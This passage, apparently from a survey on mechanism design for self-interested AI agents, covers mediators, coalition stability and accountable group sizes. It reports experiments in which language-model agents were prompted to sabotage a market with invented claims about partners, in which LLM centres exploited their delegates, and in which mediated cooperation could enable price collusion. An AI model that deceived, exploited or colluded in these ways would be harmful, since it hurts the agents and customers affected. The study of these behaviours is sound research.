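A Pareto mediator never makes delegating agents worse off in this way. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own and says whether it is delegating. The mediator calculates what each delegating agent would get if everyone took the submitted actions. It then picks actions for the delegating agents that maximise their total payoff without giving any of them less than this amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents can submit "defect" and delegate. Defecting would give them 1 each, so the mediator cooperates for both, and they get 3 each.

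In two-agent games, delegating to a Pareto mediator is never worse than taking the same action alone. But with three or more agents, the mediator's mildness can encourage free-riding. Suppose each of three agents can keep 1 or contribute it to a pot that is doubled and split equally among all three. If all contribute, each gets 2. If only two contribute, they get 4/3 each and the third gets 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

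If one agent keeps its 1 and stays out, a Pareto mediator contributes for the other two, because that raises their payoffs from 1 to 4/3. The agent that stayed out gets 7/3, more than the 2 it would get by joining. A punishing mediator would contribute nothing for the other two, leaving the agent that stayed out with 1, so in this example all three do best to join. But if one agent stays out by mistake, the other two each get 1 instead of the 4/3 they would get with a Pareto mediator.

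Mistakes are common when agents are still learning. McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators with programs that learn by trial and error. In randomly generated games, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto mediator with two agents and two actions each, but fell further behind as the number of agents or actions grew. In a game where two agents share a river and an apple orchard, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never to the punishing one. An agent that tried delegating to the punishing mediator usually did so alone, so it spent the game punishing its partner.

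A Pareto mediator needs to know the agents' payoffs, and it may get them wrong. In a restaurant game based on Yelp reviews, McAleer and colleagues gave each diner strong private tastes that the mediator could not see. The diners still did better with the mediator than without it. They also did much better than under a central planner that used the same incomplete information to assign everyone a restaurant, because diners with unusual tastes could refuse the mediator's help.

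### Mediators that only recommend

A weaker mediator gives advice and lets each agent choose its own action, as with the shared coin toss in the data-format game. Advice suits games in which agents want to match. It cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends. Tewolde and colleagues point out that unenforced promises and a leader's commitment fail for the same reason.

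A mediator's advice also depends on what agents report. Suppose a mediator asks thirty agents how much they would gain from each of two file formats, A and B, and recommends the format with the higher total. An agent that slightly prefers A can report an enormous gain from it and decide the result for everybody.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes strong mediators, which can verify what participating agents report, from weak ones, which cannot. Even with a strong mediator, an agent may gain by opting out, because its absence changes the advice the mediator gives everyone else.

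Their remedy is to limit how much any one agent's report can affect the advice to the others. The method comes from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding a measured amount of noise to results. If a report barely affects the others' behaviour, an agent has little to gain by lying or staying out. Reporting honestly and following the advice is then nearly an equilibrium, and the possible gain from cheating shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

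The result requires a game in which no agent's action has much effect on any other agent's payoff. If there is no verification, the proof by Kearns and colleagues covers only congestion games, where payoffs depend on how many agents choose each option, as when drivers choose among roads. The designer also cannot control which equilibrium the mediator recommends. The method is of little use to two agents that must agree on a format, because each agent's choice determines whether the other gets any payoff.

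### Language models that write the mediator's rule

Tewolde and colleagues left the agents to write the rule. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each agent is tempted to defect. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another, three agents contribute to a common pot, which grows by half. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price wins a bonus at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, one agent decides whether to invest with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

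Under mediation, each agent first proposed a rule stating what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating agents. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent chose to delegate or to act for itself. The rule worked through above is a good proposal for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A poor rule would have the mediator cooperate even when only one agent delegated, so the other agent could exploit the delegator by defecting.

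Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three alternatives:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round and see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Contracts.** Agents propose and vote on payments to one another that depend on their actions. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

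The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Common pot | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
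| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the common-pot game. The mechanisms made a large difference even though the agents remained selfish, and most of the reasons they gave concerned their own payoffs.

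Mediation did worst in the common-pot game, where a good rule fails if any one of the three agents doesn't delegate. The quality of the proposals mattered too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could vote for it.

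The weaker models account for most of the gap between mediation and contracts. Claude and both versions of Gemini earned between 85% and 87% of the possible gain under mediation, while Qwen earned 58% and GPT-4o 24%. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had made the weaker models rare, mediation matched contracts with a perfect score. But the selection covered only six existing models, so this result does not show that mediation would withstand an agent built to exploit it.

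A mediator also improved coordination in the Stag Hunt, raising the average payoff from 3.7 to 4.7 out of a possible 5.

Cooperation among the agents can still harm others. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two cooperating sellers both charge the highest price, which is bad for their customers. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game could have used a mediator to do the same, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

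### Mediated trades in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studies a setting closer to a working economy than one round of a simple game. It put 18 selfish agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V3, in a market for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that made two units and traded them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earned 6 − 2 = 4. An agent could also cheat in any trade by taking the other agent's goods and delivering nothing.

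The agents proposed and voted on a mediator's rule at the start, then decided for each trade whether to use it. If both sides delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. Ng and Shen compared this with seven other arrangements. After round 50 they added 4 programs that always cheated, then 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150. The payoffs below are averages for the honest agents over the whole run.

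| Arrangement | What it added to ordinary messages | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator that carries out trades for agents that delegate | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | The option to drop cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A penalty of 6 for failing to deliver | 1,130 |
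| Reputation | A public score for reliability | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A fee of 1 to file a case against a cheat | 852 |
| Private punishment | The option to pay 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but below ordinary messages here, probably because agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade. Delegating to the mediator took a single action and had no fee. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, 8,330 with mediation and 12,563 with messages alone.

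Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available deterred cheating even when agents didn't use it. Agents could also see how each partner had behaved before, which may have been enough to deter cheating in some of the unmediated trades.

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market, and improved those instructions over six versions. Under the most damaging version, the models mixed facts about past trades with invented claims about partners' motives, and flooded honest agents with tempting offers. This lowered the honest agents' total payoff by 13.3%, to 1,350.

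This suggests that the market was resilient, but Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Their first set of saboteurs raised the honest agents' payoff by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade. If chance alone can produce swings of that size, it could also explain part of the 13.3% loss and the gaps between neighbouring rows in the table. Mediation's 29% lead over messages alone is harder to attribute to chance.

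The experiment also shows that many agents can delegate a single matter to one party and still make their other decisions themselves. The mediator carried out thousands of agreements between pairs of agents, but the agents decided what to produce and whom to trade with.

### Mediating which agents people deploy

Before agents meet, their owners have already chosen models and tools for them, and those choices affect one another too. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this earlier stage as a game of its own. In their main example, two owners each choose a strong or a cheap model for negotiating a contract. Owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. Three of the possible outcomes are:

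| Choice | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

In the only equilibrium, both owners choose cheap models and owner 2 uses the tool. If the platform bans the tool, both keep their cheap models and the total rises to 8.47, but owner 2 loses 0.05. A voluntary mediator could not achieve that result, because owner 2 can guarantee itself at least 3.90 by refusing to delegate and using a cheap model with the tool. The mediator could achieve the total of 8.14, which both owners prefer to the equilibrium. Gaining the remaining 0.33 requires a platform that can impose rules on owners that have not agreed to them.

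A mediator can also influence choices by promising payments. In the data-format game, suppose a platform promises agent 1 a bonus of 2 if it uses A while agent 2 uses B, and promises agent 2 a bonus of 3 if it uses A while agent 1 uses B. Agent 1 now gets 2 from A whatever agent 2 does, and at most 1 from B. Agent 2 gets 1 from A and 0 from B if agent 1 uses A, and 3 from A and 2 from B if agent 1 uses B. Both therefore use A, which settles equilibrium selection without the platform having to pay, provided the agents believe the promises.

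Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their approach to existing data on bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised the total payoff at equilibrium by about 11.3%. With the outdated version included, the restriction could have left the owners worse off than no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, and offering vouchers if both owners followed the advice, raised the total payoff by about 29.6%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total. These results were calculated from average payoffs, and no real owners faced the choices.

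### Whether the mediator will keep its rule

All these models assume that the mediator does what it has announced. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) states this assumption explicitly for mediators that communicate with players. The mediator has no incentives, so it cannot gain by departing from its strategy. A real mediator might take a bribe. When both agents delegate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, agent 1 would gain 2 if the mediator secretly defected for it and cooperated for agent 2.

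How much this matters depends on what the agents expect of each other. Suppose agent 2 thinks there is a chance ε that the mediator will betray it and leave it with 0. If agent 1 delegates with probability q and otherwise defects, agent 2 expects a payoff of (1 − ε)(1 + 2q) from delegating and 1 from defecting. If agent 2 is sure that agent 1 will delegate (q = 1), it should delegate too as long as ε is below 2/3. Agents can therefore accept a fairly unreliable mediator if cooperation is valuable enough.

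But doubt about the mediator also makes it harder for delegation to get started. With ε = 10%, agent 2 should delegate only if q is above about 6%, whereas with a perfectly reliable mediator any positive q would be enough. If agent 1 is certain to defect, delegating now gives agent 2 only 0.9 instead of 1, so mutual defection is no longer a fragile equilibrium.

A practical reply is to make the mediator a short program that everyone can read. CoopEval and the marketplace simulation both did this in effect, because the experimenters' own software carried out the winning rule. Neither experiment tested a dishonest mediator. A rule that only counts delegating agents is easy to check, but a Pareto mediator that estimates everyone's payoffs is not. Whoever runs the program may also be able to change it.

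Agents can sometimes do without a mediator. As the results on agreement protocols showed, if the group is large enough, conversation can replace a mediator that only gives advice, but talk alone cannot bind an agent to cooperate. Program equilibrium can bind agents because their programs read one another before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves give both agents a payoff of 3.

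Such programs need careful design. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that conditional commitments can lead to circular reasoning or fail to determine an outcome. If each program cooperates exactly when the other does, their instructions are satisfied whether both cooperate or both defect. Two programs that try to simulate each other may never finish.

Being able to refuse also gives agents some protection, but only before they delegate. An agent that discovers the mediator broke its rule can play for itself next time, so a mediator with its own goals can keep agents only by leaving them better off than they would be alone.

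## How large a group under one centre can grow

Unlike a mediator that follows a published rule, most agents that decide for others have a payoff of their own, and they may use their position to increase it at the others' expense. The others' main protection is that they can leave, but a centre with many members loses little when one leaves. A group can therefore grow too large for the threat of leaving to protect its members.

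### Why a group of everyone may split

Coalition theory studies which groups form when agents can make binding agreements and divide the proceeds as they like. It starts from a function v, where v(S) is the total payoff that group S can secure for itself. A game is superadditive if any two separate groups do at least as well together as apart:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

In a superadditive game, a single group of all the agents creates at least as much value as any division of them into smaller groups, but it may still split. Suppose three agents earn nothing alone, any two can earn 6 together, and all three can earn 8. An equal split gives each about 2.67, so two of them would do better to leave and take 3 each. Unequal splits fail too, because any two agents will leave unless they receive at least 6 between them. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each agent twice, so twice the total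 must be at least 18, and the group would have to earn at least 9 to stay together, which is more than the 8 it can earn.

The core, the set of divisions from which no group of agents would gain by leaving, is empty in this example. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives the general rule for three agents that earn nothing alone. If any pair can earn a and all three together can earn b, the core is empty unless b is at least 3a/2. The job for exactly two agents, where no mediator could hold three candidates together, is the case a = b = 4.

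Leaving doesn't settle the matter either. If agents 1 and 2 leave and take 3 each, agent 3 can offer agent 2 a payoff of 4 and keep 2. Agent 1 can then offer agent 3 a payoff of 3, and so on without end. Ray shows that allowing only departures by groups with a stable agreement of their own doesn't change the core if only members of the departing group can upset that agreement. If outsiders can upset it too, as agent 3 does here, it is unclear which threats to leave the agents should take seriously.

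When a group's payoff depends only on its size, Ray gives a simpler test. The core is non-empty exactly when no smaller group earns more per member than the full group.

Large groups may also create less value. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, scored each group by its best member on each skill and subtracted a coordination penalty that rises faster than the group's size. In their example, two agents are worth 0.21 together and three are worth 0.07. The same formula gives each agent between 0.30 and 0.34 on its own, so none of them should join a group. They also asked older language models, such as GPT-4, to choose their groups. In 41.8% of episodes with ordinary prompts, the models reached an arrangement that no single agent had reason to leave. Prompts that took the models through comparing their options step by step raised this to 73.2%.

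Differences among members also limit how large a group can grow. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, weigh the benefits of a large country against the difficulty of governing a diverse population. In their model, countries usually end up smaller and more numerous than is efficient.

Even when the core is not empty, it may allow many ways to divide the earnings. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example of three warehouse agents that can earn 36 together. Alone they earn 10, 10 and 4. The first two can earn 26 as a pair, and either of them can earn 16 with the third. The third agent's share can be anything from 4 to 10 without giving any group a reason to leave. Somebody has to set the division, and an agent with that power can favour itself.

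### A centre that can exploit its members

In a model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, each agent either stays independent or joins a constituency, in which one centre decides for all the members. Every constituency, whatever its size, pays the same cost κ per round, such as the price of a shared server, and its members split it equally. Members other than the centre, called delegates, also lose ℓ per round because they give up control over their own decisions.

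The centre can exploit any of its delegates, taking an amount d from that delegate each round. This transfer represents any use of authority against a member, such as giving it the worst tasks. The table below gives the payoffs per round in a constituency of m agents, including the centre. The last column uses the values from the paper's simulations, κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6 and d = 0.4, for a constituency of seven.

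| Position | Payoff per round | Payoff if m = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agent | −κ | −1 |
| Centre that exploits k delegates | −κ/m + kd | −0.14 + 0.4k |
| Delegate, not exploited | −κ/m − ℓ | −0.74 |
| Delegate, exploited | −κ/m − ℓ − d | −1.14 |

Coalition theory would favour a single constituency here. When two constituencies combine, they save one fixed cost of 1, but one of the two centres becomes a delegate and loses 0.6, so the total payoff rises by 0.4. The average payoff per member also rises with group size, from −0.73 for three members to −0.66 for seven and −0.61 for thirty, so the group of everyone passes Ray's test.

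Exploitation doesn't change these totals, because the centre gains exactly what the delegate loses. But coalition theory assumes that the members can commit to a division of the total, and in this model nothing binds the centre to one. The members therefore have to consider whether the centre will find exploitation worthwhile.

### The smallest group worth joining

An agent that joins a constituency of size m pays κ/m instead of κ, but loses ℓ. If the centre does not exploit it, joining pays when

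κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, which means m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

With κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, the limit is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile constituency has three members. In a group of two, the delegate bears half the fixed cost and loses 0.6, for a total of 1.10, more than the 1 it would bear alone. In a group of three, the total is 0.93. If ℓ is as large as κ, no group is large enough to make joining worthwhile.

### The largest group in which exit restrains the centre

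Delegates commit for a period of L rounds, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call an epoch, and can leave or change their arrangements only between epochs. After each round, the whole interaction continues with probability δ, so the agents multiply a payoff s rounds ahead by δ^s.

Suppose the centre begins an epoch by exploiting one delegate. It collects d in each of the L rounds, so its expected gain is

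d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

When the epoch ends, the delegate notices and leaves with probability α. The remaining members then split the fixed cost among m − 1 agents instead of m, which raises the centre's share by

κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/(m(m − 1)).

The centre pays this extra amount in every later round, if nobody replaces the delegate. Its expected loss is therefore αδ^L/(1 − δ) times that amount. Exploitation does not pay when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

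m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L)).

The simulations used δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1 (exploited delegates always leave), which makes the right-hand side about 48.5. The largest constituency within the limit therefore has seven members, since 7 × 6 = 42 and 8 × 7 = 56. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call constituencies within the limit "accountable".

| Size of constituency | What a delegate pays per round if not exploited | Centre's gain from exploiting one delegate | Centre's loss when that delegate leaves |
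|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A delegate benefits more from being in a larger group as long as the centre does not abuse its position, but the centre has less reason to refrain from abuse as the group grows.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that exploiting several delegates at once is never profitable for the centre if exploiting one isn't, because each departure makes the next one more expensive. Above the limit, the centre may exploit many delegates. By the figures in the table, the centre of a group of thirty gains most by exploiting 23 of its 29 delegates. It gains about 45 and loses about 10 in higher fees, and its group shrinks to seven. It stops there because it would lose more than it gained by driving away one more member.

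The upper limit depends heavily on how quickly and reliably delegates can leave. It is 7 if they can leave after every fifth round, 16 if they can leave after every round, and 3 if they must stay for 20 rounds. It also depends on α, the probability that a delegate detects exploitation and then leaves. The limit is 5 when α is 50% and 4 when α is 25%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention an experiment by Chávez and colleagues that fits this pattern. Chilean fishers often formed a single group when monitoring was inexpensive, and formed many smaller groups when there was no monitoring.

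A higher fixed cost widens the range in both directions, because it gives delegates more reason to join and the centre more reason to keep them. The range would vanish if a delegate lost 0.9 instead of 0.6 by giving up control, because no group smaller than ten would be worth joining and no group larger than seven would be accountable.

### How many centres thirty agents need

If all thirty agents are divided into constituencies of 3 to 7 members, there must be at least 5 constituencies (30/7, rounded up) and at most 10 (30/3). Every number from 5 to 10 is possible. For example, five constituencies could have six members each. In general, n agents can form q constituencies of m_min to m_max members exactly when q is at least n/m_max and at most n/m_min. A group larger than m_max must therefore be polycentric if every agent is to belong to an accountable constituency.

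Some numbers of agents can't be fully divided into constituencies of an allowed size. If each constituency could have only 5 to 7 agents, eight agents would be too many for one constituency and too few for two, so at least one agent would have to stay independent.

The theorem identifies the arrangements that satisfy both limits, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that it does not predict which one agents will choose. Five constituencies of six delegates each are unstable if delegates can move freely. Each delegate loses 1/6 + 0.6 = 0.77 per round, but one who moved to another constituency would make it a group of seven and lose only 0.74. The next delegate to join that group would lose 0.73 if the centre still treated everyone well. But an eighth member takes the group past the limit, and the centre then no longer has a reason to restrain itself.

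Delegates do not necessarily leave a group that is too large. In a group of 14, a delegate does better than it would alone as long as the centre exploits it in fewer than about 82% of rounds. In a group of seven, the threshold is about 64%. An agent may therefore reasonably join a large group even if it expects the centre to exploit it much of the time.

### Thirty agents choosing their own centres

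Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They instructed the agents to maximise their own payoffs and described exploitation to them neutrally, as an "alternative treatment" that moved payoff from a delegate to the centre. Each simulation lasted 20 epochs of five rounds, and the agents did not know when it would end.

Between epochs, the agents reorganised in a fixed order. Exploited delegates left first. Each centre then decided whether to continue, and its remaining delegates decided whether to stay. Any free agent could then volunteer to become a new centre, and the software picked one volunteer at random. Finally, each agent still free chose to join a centre or remain independent.

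The ten simulations were run in five pairs, and the two simulations in each pair used the same random draws. In one, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of all thirty. In the other, all the agents began independent, then one volunteer became the first centre and the others chose whether to join it.

An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two constituencies had between three and seven members. By this measure, all ten simulations became polycentric at some point, and 117 of the 200 epochs were polycentric. The first epoch could not be polycentric because both starting conditions allowed only one centre. The polycentric arrangements did not last, as constituencies grew to as many as 14 members, exploited their members, lost them and formed again, often around new centres. One simulation stayed polycentric for ten epochs in a row, and each of the others had at least one stretch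 of two or more polycentric epochs.

| | One centre at the start | All independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

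The word "polycentric" could make these results sound better than they are. An epoch counts as polycentric if it has at least two small constituencies, even if most agents are in a much larger one or on their own. Agents spent less than a third of their time in constituencies of the size considered accountable in the theory, and centres exploited delegates about half the time.

The last two rows compare each agent's payoff with the −1 it would have received alone. A constituency of seven gains a total of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 per round. If the centre exploits nobody, it receives 0.86, or 36% of that gain. If it exploits four of its six delegates, it receives 2.46, or 102%, and the delegates are collectively worse off than if they had never joined. This happened to delegates in four of the five simulations that began with one centre, and in none of the others. With only five pairs of simulations,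 the comparison between the two starting conditions is suggestive at most.

### How two models used the same authority

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the same rules, history and options that Luna had when making its decisions, but not Luna's choices. Sol's answers did not affect what happened next, so the comparison does not show how a society of Sol agents would develop.

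Both models almost always volunteered to become a centre. Across 4,551 decisions, Luna did so 96.5% of the time and Sol 99.2%. They differed more once they were centres. Across 1,988 decisions in that position, Luna began exploiting at least one more delegate 31.8% of the time and Sol 41.8%.

| Share of decisions that began new exploitation | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Constituencies of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
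| Constituencies of 8 or more | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulations that began with one centre | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Simulations that began with all independent | 28.1% | 44.3% |

As the theory suggests, both models exploited more often in constituencies above the limit. But exploitation was also common below it, where it should not have benefited the centre. A centre decided whether to exploit in every round, so the chance that it did so at least once during an epoch was higher than the rate for a single decision.

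When Luna did exploit, it targeted 82% of the available delegates, compared with Sol's 74%. Sol was more likely to add new targets in the second, third and fourth rounds of an epoch. These late additions are hard to explain by payoffs, because a delegate leaves at the end of the epoch no matter when the exploitation began. A centre that waits until the fifth round gets 0.4 for losing a member, when it could have got 1.96.

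The models' explanations also differed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used software to sort them into four themes, and looked at the 440 cases in which Sol exploited and Luna did not. The long-term rise in fees had an average weight of 67% in Luna's explanations and 3% in Sol's. Turnover, including the prospect that other agents would fill the empty places, had a weight of 65% in Sol's explanations and 15% in Luna's. A model's explanation does not establish what caused its choice, but the difference matches an assumption the theory depends on.

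### Why replaceable members have little hold over a centre

The upper limit of seven assumes that nobody ever replaces a delegate that leaves. Suppose instead that the centre finds a replacement after one epoch. It then pays the higher fee for only five rounds, and the condition for accountability becomes

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/d,

which is about 2.4 with the simulation's values. Only a constituency of two satisfies it, and a constituency of two is not worth joining. The empty place would have to last at least three epochs before even a group of three was accountable. In the simulations, centres could often attract new delegates, so Sol's expectation was probably closer to the actual rules than Luna's.

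Political scientists have reached a similar conclusion about governments. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) describes a government that has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives the benefit back only if it values keeping the citizen at more than 1 and the citizen has somewhere better to go, so a good alternative is not enough by itself to give the citizen influence. On the same scale, the centre in the delegation model values keeping a delegate at 1.15 in a group of seven and 0.87 in a group of eight. In the political model, citizens with nowhere to go stay and keep quiet whether or not the government depends on them, so their obedience doesn't show whether it does.

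Delegates would have much more power if they left together. Suppose all of them left whenever the centre exploited any one of them. The centre might then as well exploit everybody, and the limit on size becomes

m ≤ κδ^L/(d(1 − δ^L)),

or about 48 members. In a group of thirty, the centre would gain 57 and lose 92, so it would do better to exploit nobody. The members would need to learn of one another's treatment and agree on where to go. A delegate that left a group of thirty to work alone would lose 0.37 per round, but 29 delegates that moved together to a new centre would each lose almost nothing, apart from the one that became the centre, which would gain.

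In the simulations, agents could not send messages to warn one another or plan a joint departure, and each delegate saw only its own treatment. A centre that exploited half its members could therefore still appear fair to the other half and to every agent outside. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect that reputation, outside audits or collective exit could keep centres with larger constituencies accountable, but they did not test any of these.

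Members may also have no way to leave at all. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw from a shared pool that doubled after each round, up to a maximum, and collapsed if they took too much. In one version, a "king" moved last and could take everything that was left. Across six models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was on average 77% lower than among equals, and the total payoff was 68% lower. GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run, and in the run that Borah shows in detail, its king took little until the final round and then took a large share. This fits the role of δ in the delegation model, since a centre with no future loses no later gains by exploiting its members. But Borah's king did not decide for the others, and the results cannot show how much exit would have helped because no version of the game let members leave.

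### What the simulation's rules made likely

Some of the splitting in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations followed from the rules. An exploited delegate had to leave, even if it would have preferred to stay. In a group of 14, for example, it might have accepted some exploitation for the lower fee. Each abuse therefore released agents that other centres could recruit. The rules allowed only one new centre between epochs, but nearly every free agent volunteered to lead, so there was almost always a new centre to join.

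Readmission worked in the opposite direction. A delegate that left could not return immediately, but before each later choice it had a 50% chance of regaining the option, which then stayed open. The agents did not know this rule. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included it because permanent bans would gradually have used up every agent's options and broken up the constituencies for reasons unrelated to strategy. They compare it to the arrival of new members in a real organisation. The probability of readmission matters a great deal because it helps determine how soon a centre can refill its places, and thus whether losing a member harms the centre, but the published simulations used only the 50% value.

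All thirty agents in each simulation were also copies of one model with the same instructions. Having several centres protects a delegate only if some of them behave better than others. Copies of Luna may tend to exploit in the same situations, in which case a delegate that leaves one centre would be treated much the same at the next. Luna and Sol disagreed about whether to exploit in 34% of matched cases, which suggests that a mixed population would offer more choice. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not simulate a mixed population, and their comparison of Luna with Sol does not measure how similarly two Luna centres behave.

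Some evidence suggests that mixing models affects whether leaders change. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five whose members elected a manager and could not leave. Groups that used a single model kept their first manager in all 27 elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Those changes involved two models, Claude and Grok, trading the position.

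## Creating an authority that can reward and punish

Agents that expect one another not to contribute to a common project may choose to set up an authority that punishes those that don't. Suppose five agents each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a shared project. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every agent, including the one that gave it. If everyone contributes, each gets 5 × 0.4 = 2. But whatever the others do, an agent is 0.6 better off keeping its unit, because it keeps 1 and gives up only 0.4. All five therefore keep their units and get 1 each.

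A fine of more than 0.6 for keeping the unit would remove the temptation. Getting agents to accept the fine is difficult because those that stay outside the authority still receive 0.4 from every unit its members contribute.

### Why only three of the five join

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) models this choice in three stages. First, each agent says whether it is willing to join an organisation that fines members who don't contribute in full. Second, the willing agents learn how many of them there are, and the organisation forms only if they all approve it. Third, every agent decides how much to contribute. Members contribute in full to avoid the fine, and non-members contribute nothing.

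If running the organisation costs nothing, the payoffs in the five-agent example are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that had stayed out would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 2.6 |

Two members would not approve an organisation, because each would get less than the 1 it can have without one. Three members would approve it, since each would get 1.2. None of the three gains by withdrawing, because the remaining two would then reject the organisation and the agent that withdrew would get 1. An outsider would not join either, since its payoff would fall from 2.2 to 1.6. With four or five members, any one of them does better by withdrawing, because the rest will still approve the organisation. Three is therefore the only stable size if agents approve every organisation that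 benefits them.

The model thus predicts an authority that covers only part of the group. In a group of thirty with the same return of 0.4, three members would still be enough to make an organisation worthwhile, so 27 agents would stay out. Members would get 1.2 each, compared with 12 each if all thirty contributed.

The model also does not determine which three agents join, and each would rather be an outsider. If the five agents cannot coordinate on who joins, then in one equilibrium each volunteers with about 31% probability. At least three then volunteer only 18% of the time, and the average payoff is 1.11.

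A more expensive authority needs more members. Three members gain 0.2 each, so they will pay at most 0.6 in total to run it, while four will pay up to 2.4 and five up to 5.

The result changes if the organisation can form only when everyone joins. Each agent then chooses between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 1, so all five join. Under the original rules, agents could reach the same outcome in equilibrium by refusing to approve any smaller organisation. That refusal may not be credible, because if only three selfish agents join, they would rather approve the organisation and get 1.2 each than refuse and get 1.

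### What people did

Kosfeld and colleagues tested the model on groups of four people who played together for 20 rounds. Each person had 20 points per round, and an organisation cost its members 2 points in total. The smallest worthwhile organisation had three members when the return was 0.4 per point and two when it was 0.65. To keep the game simple, the software made members contribute everything, so nobody had to impose a fine.

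| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worthwhile organisation | 3 members | 2 members |
| Rounds in which an organisation formed | 43% | 61% |
| Organisations formed that included all four | 83% | 68% |
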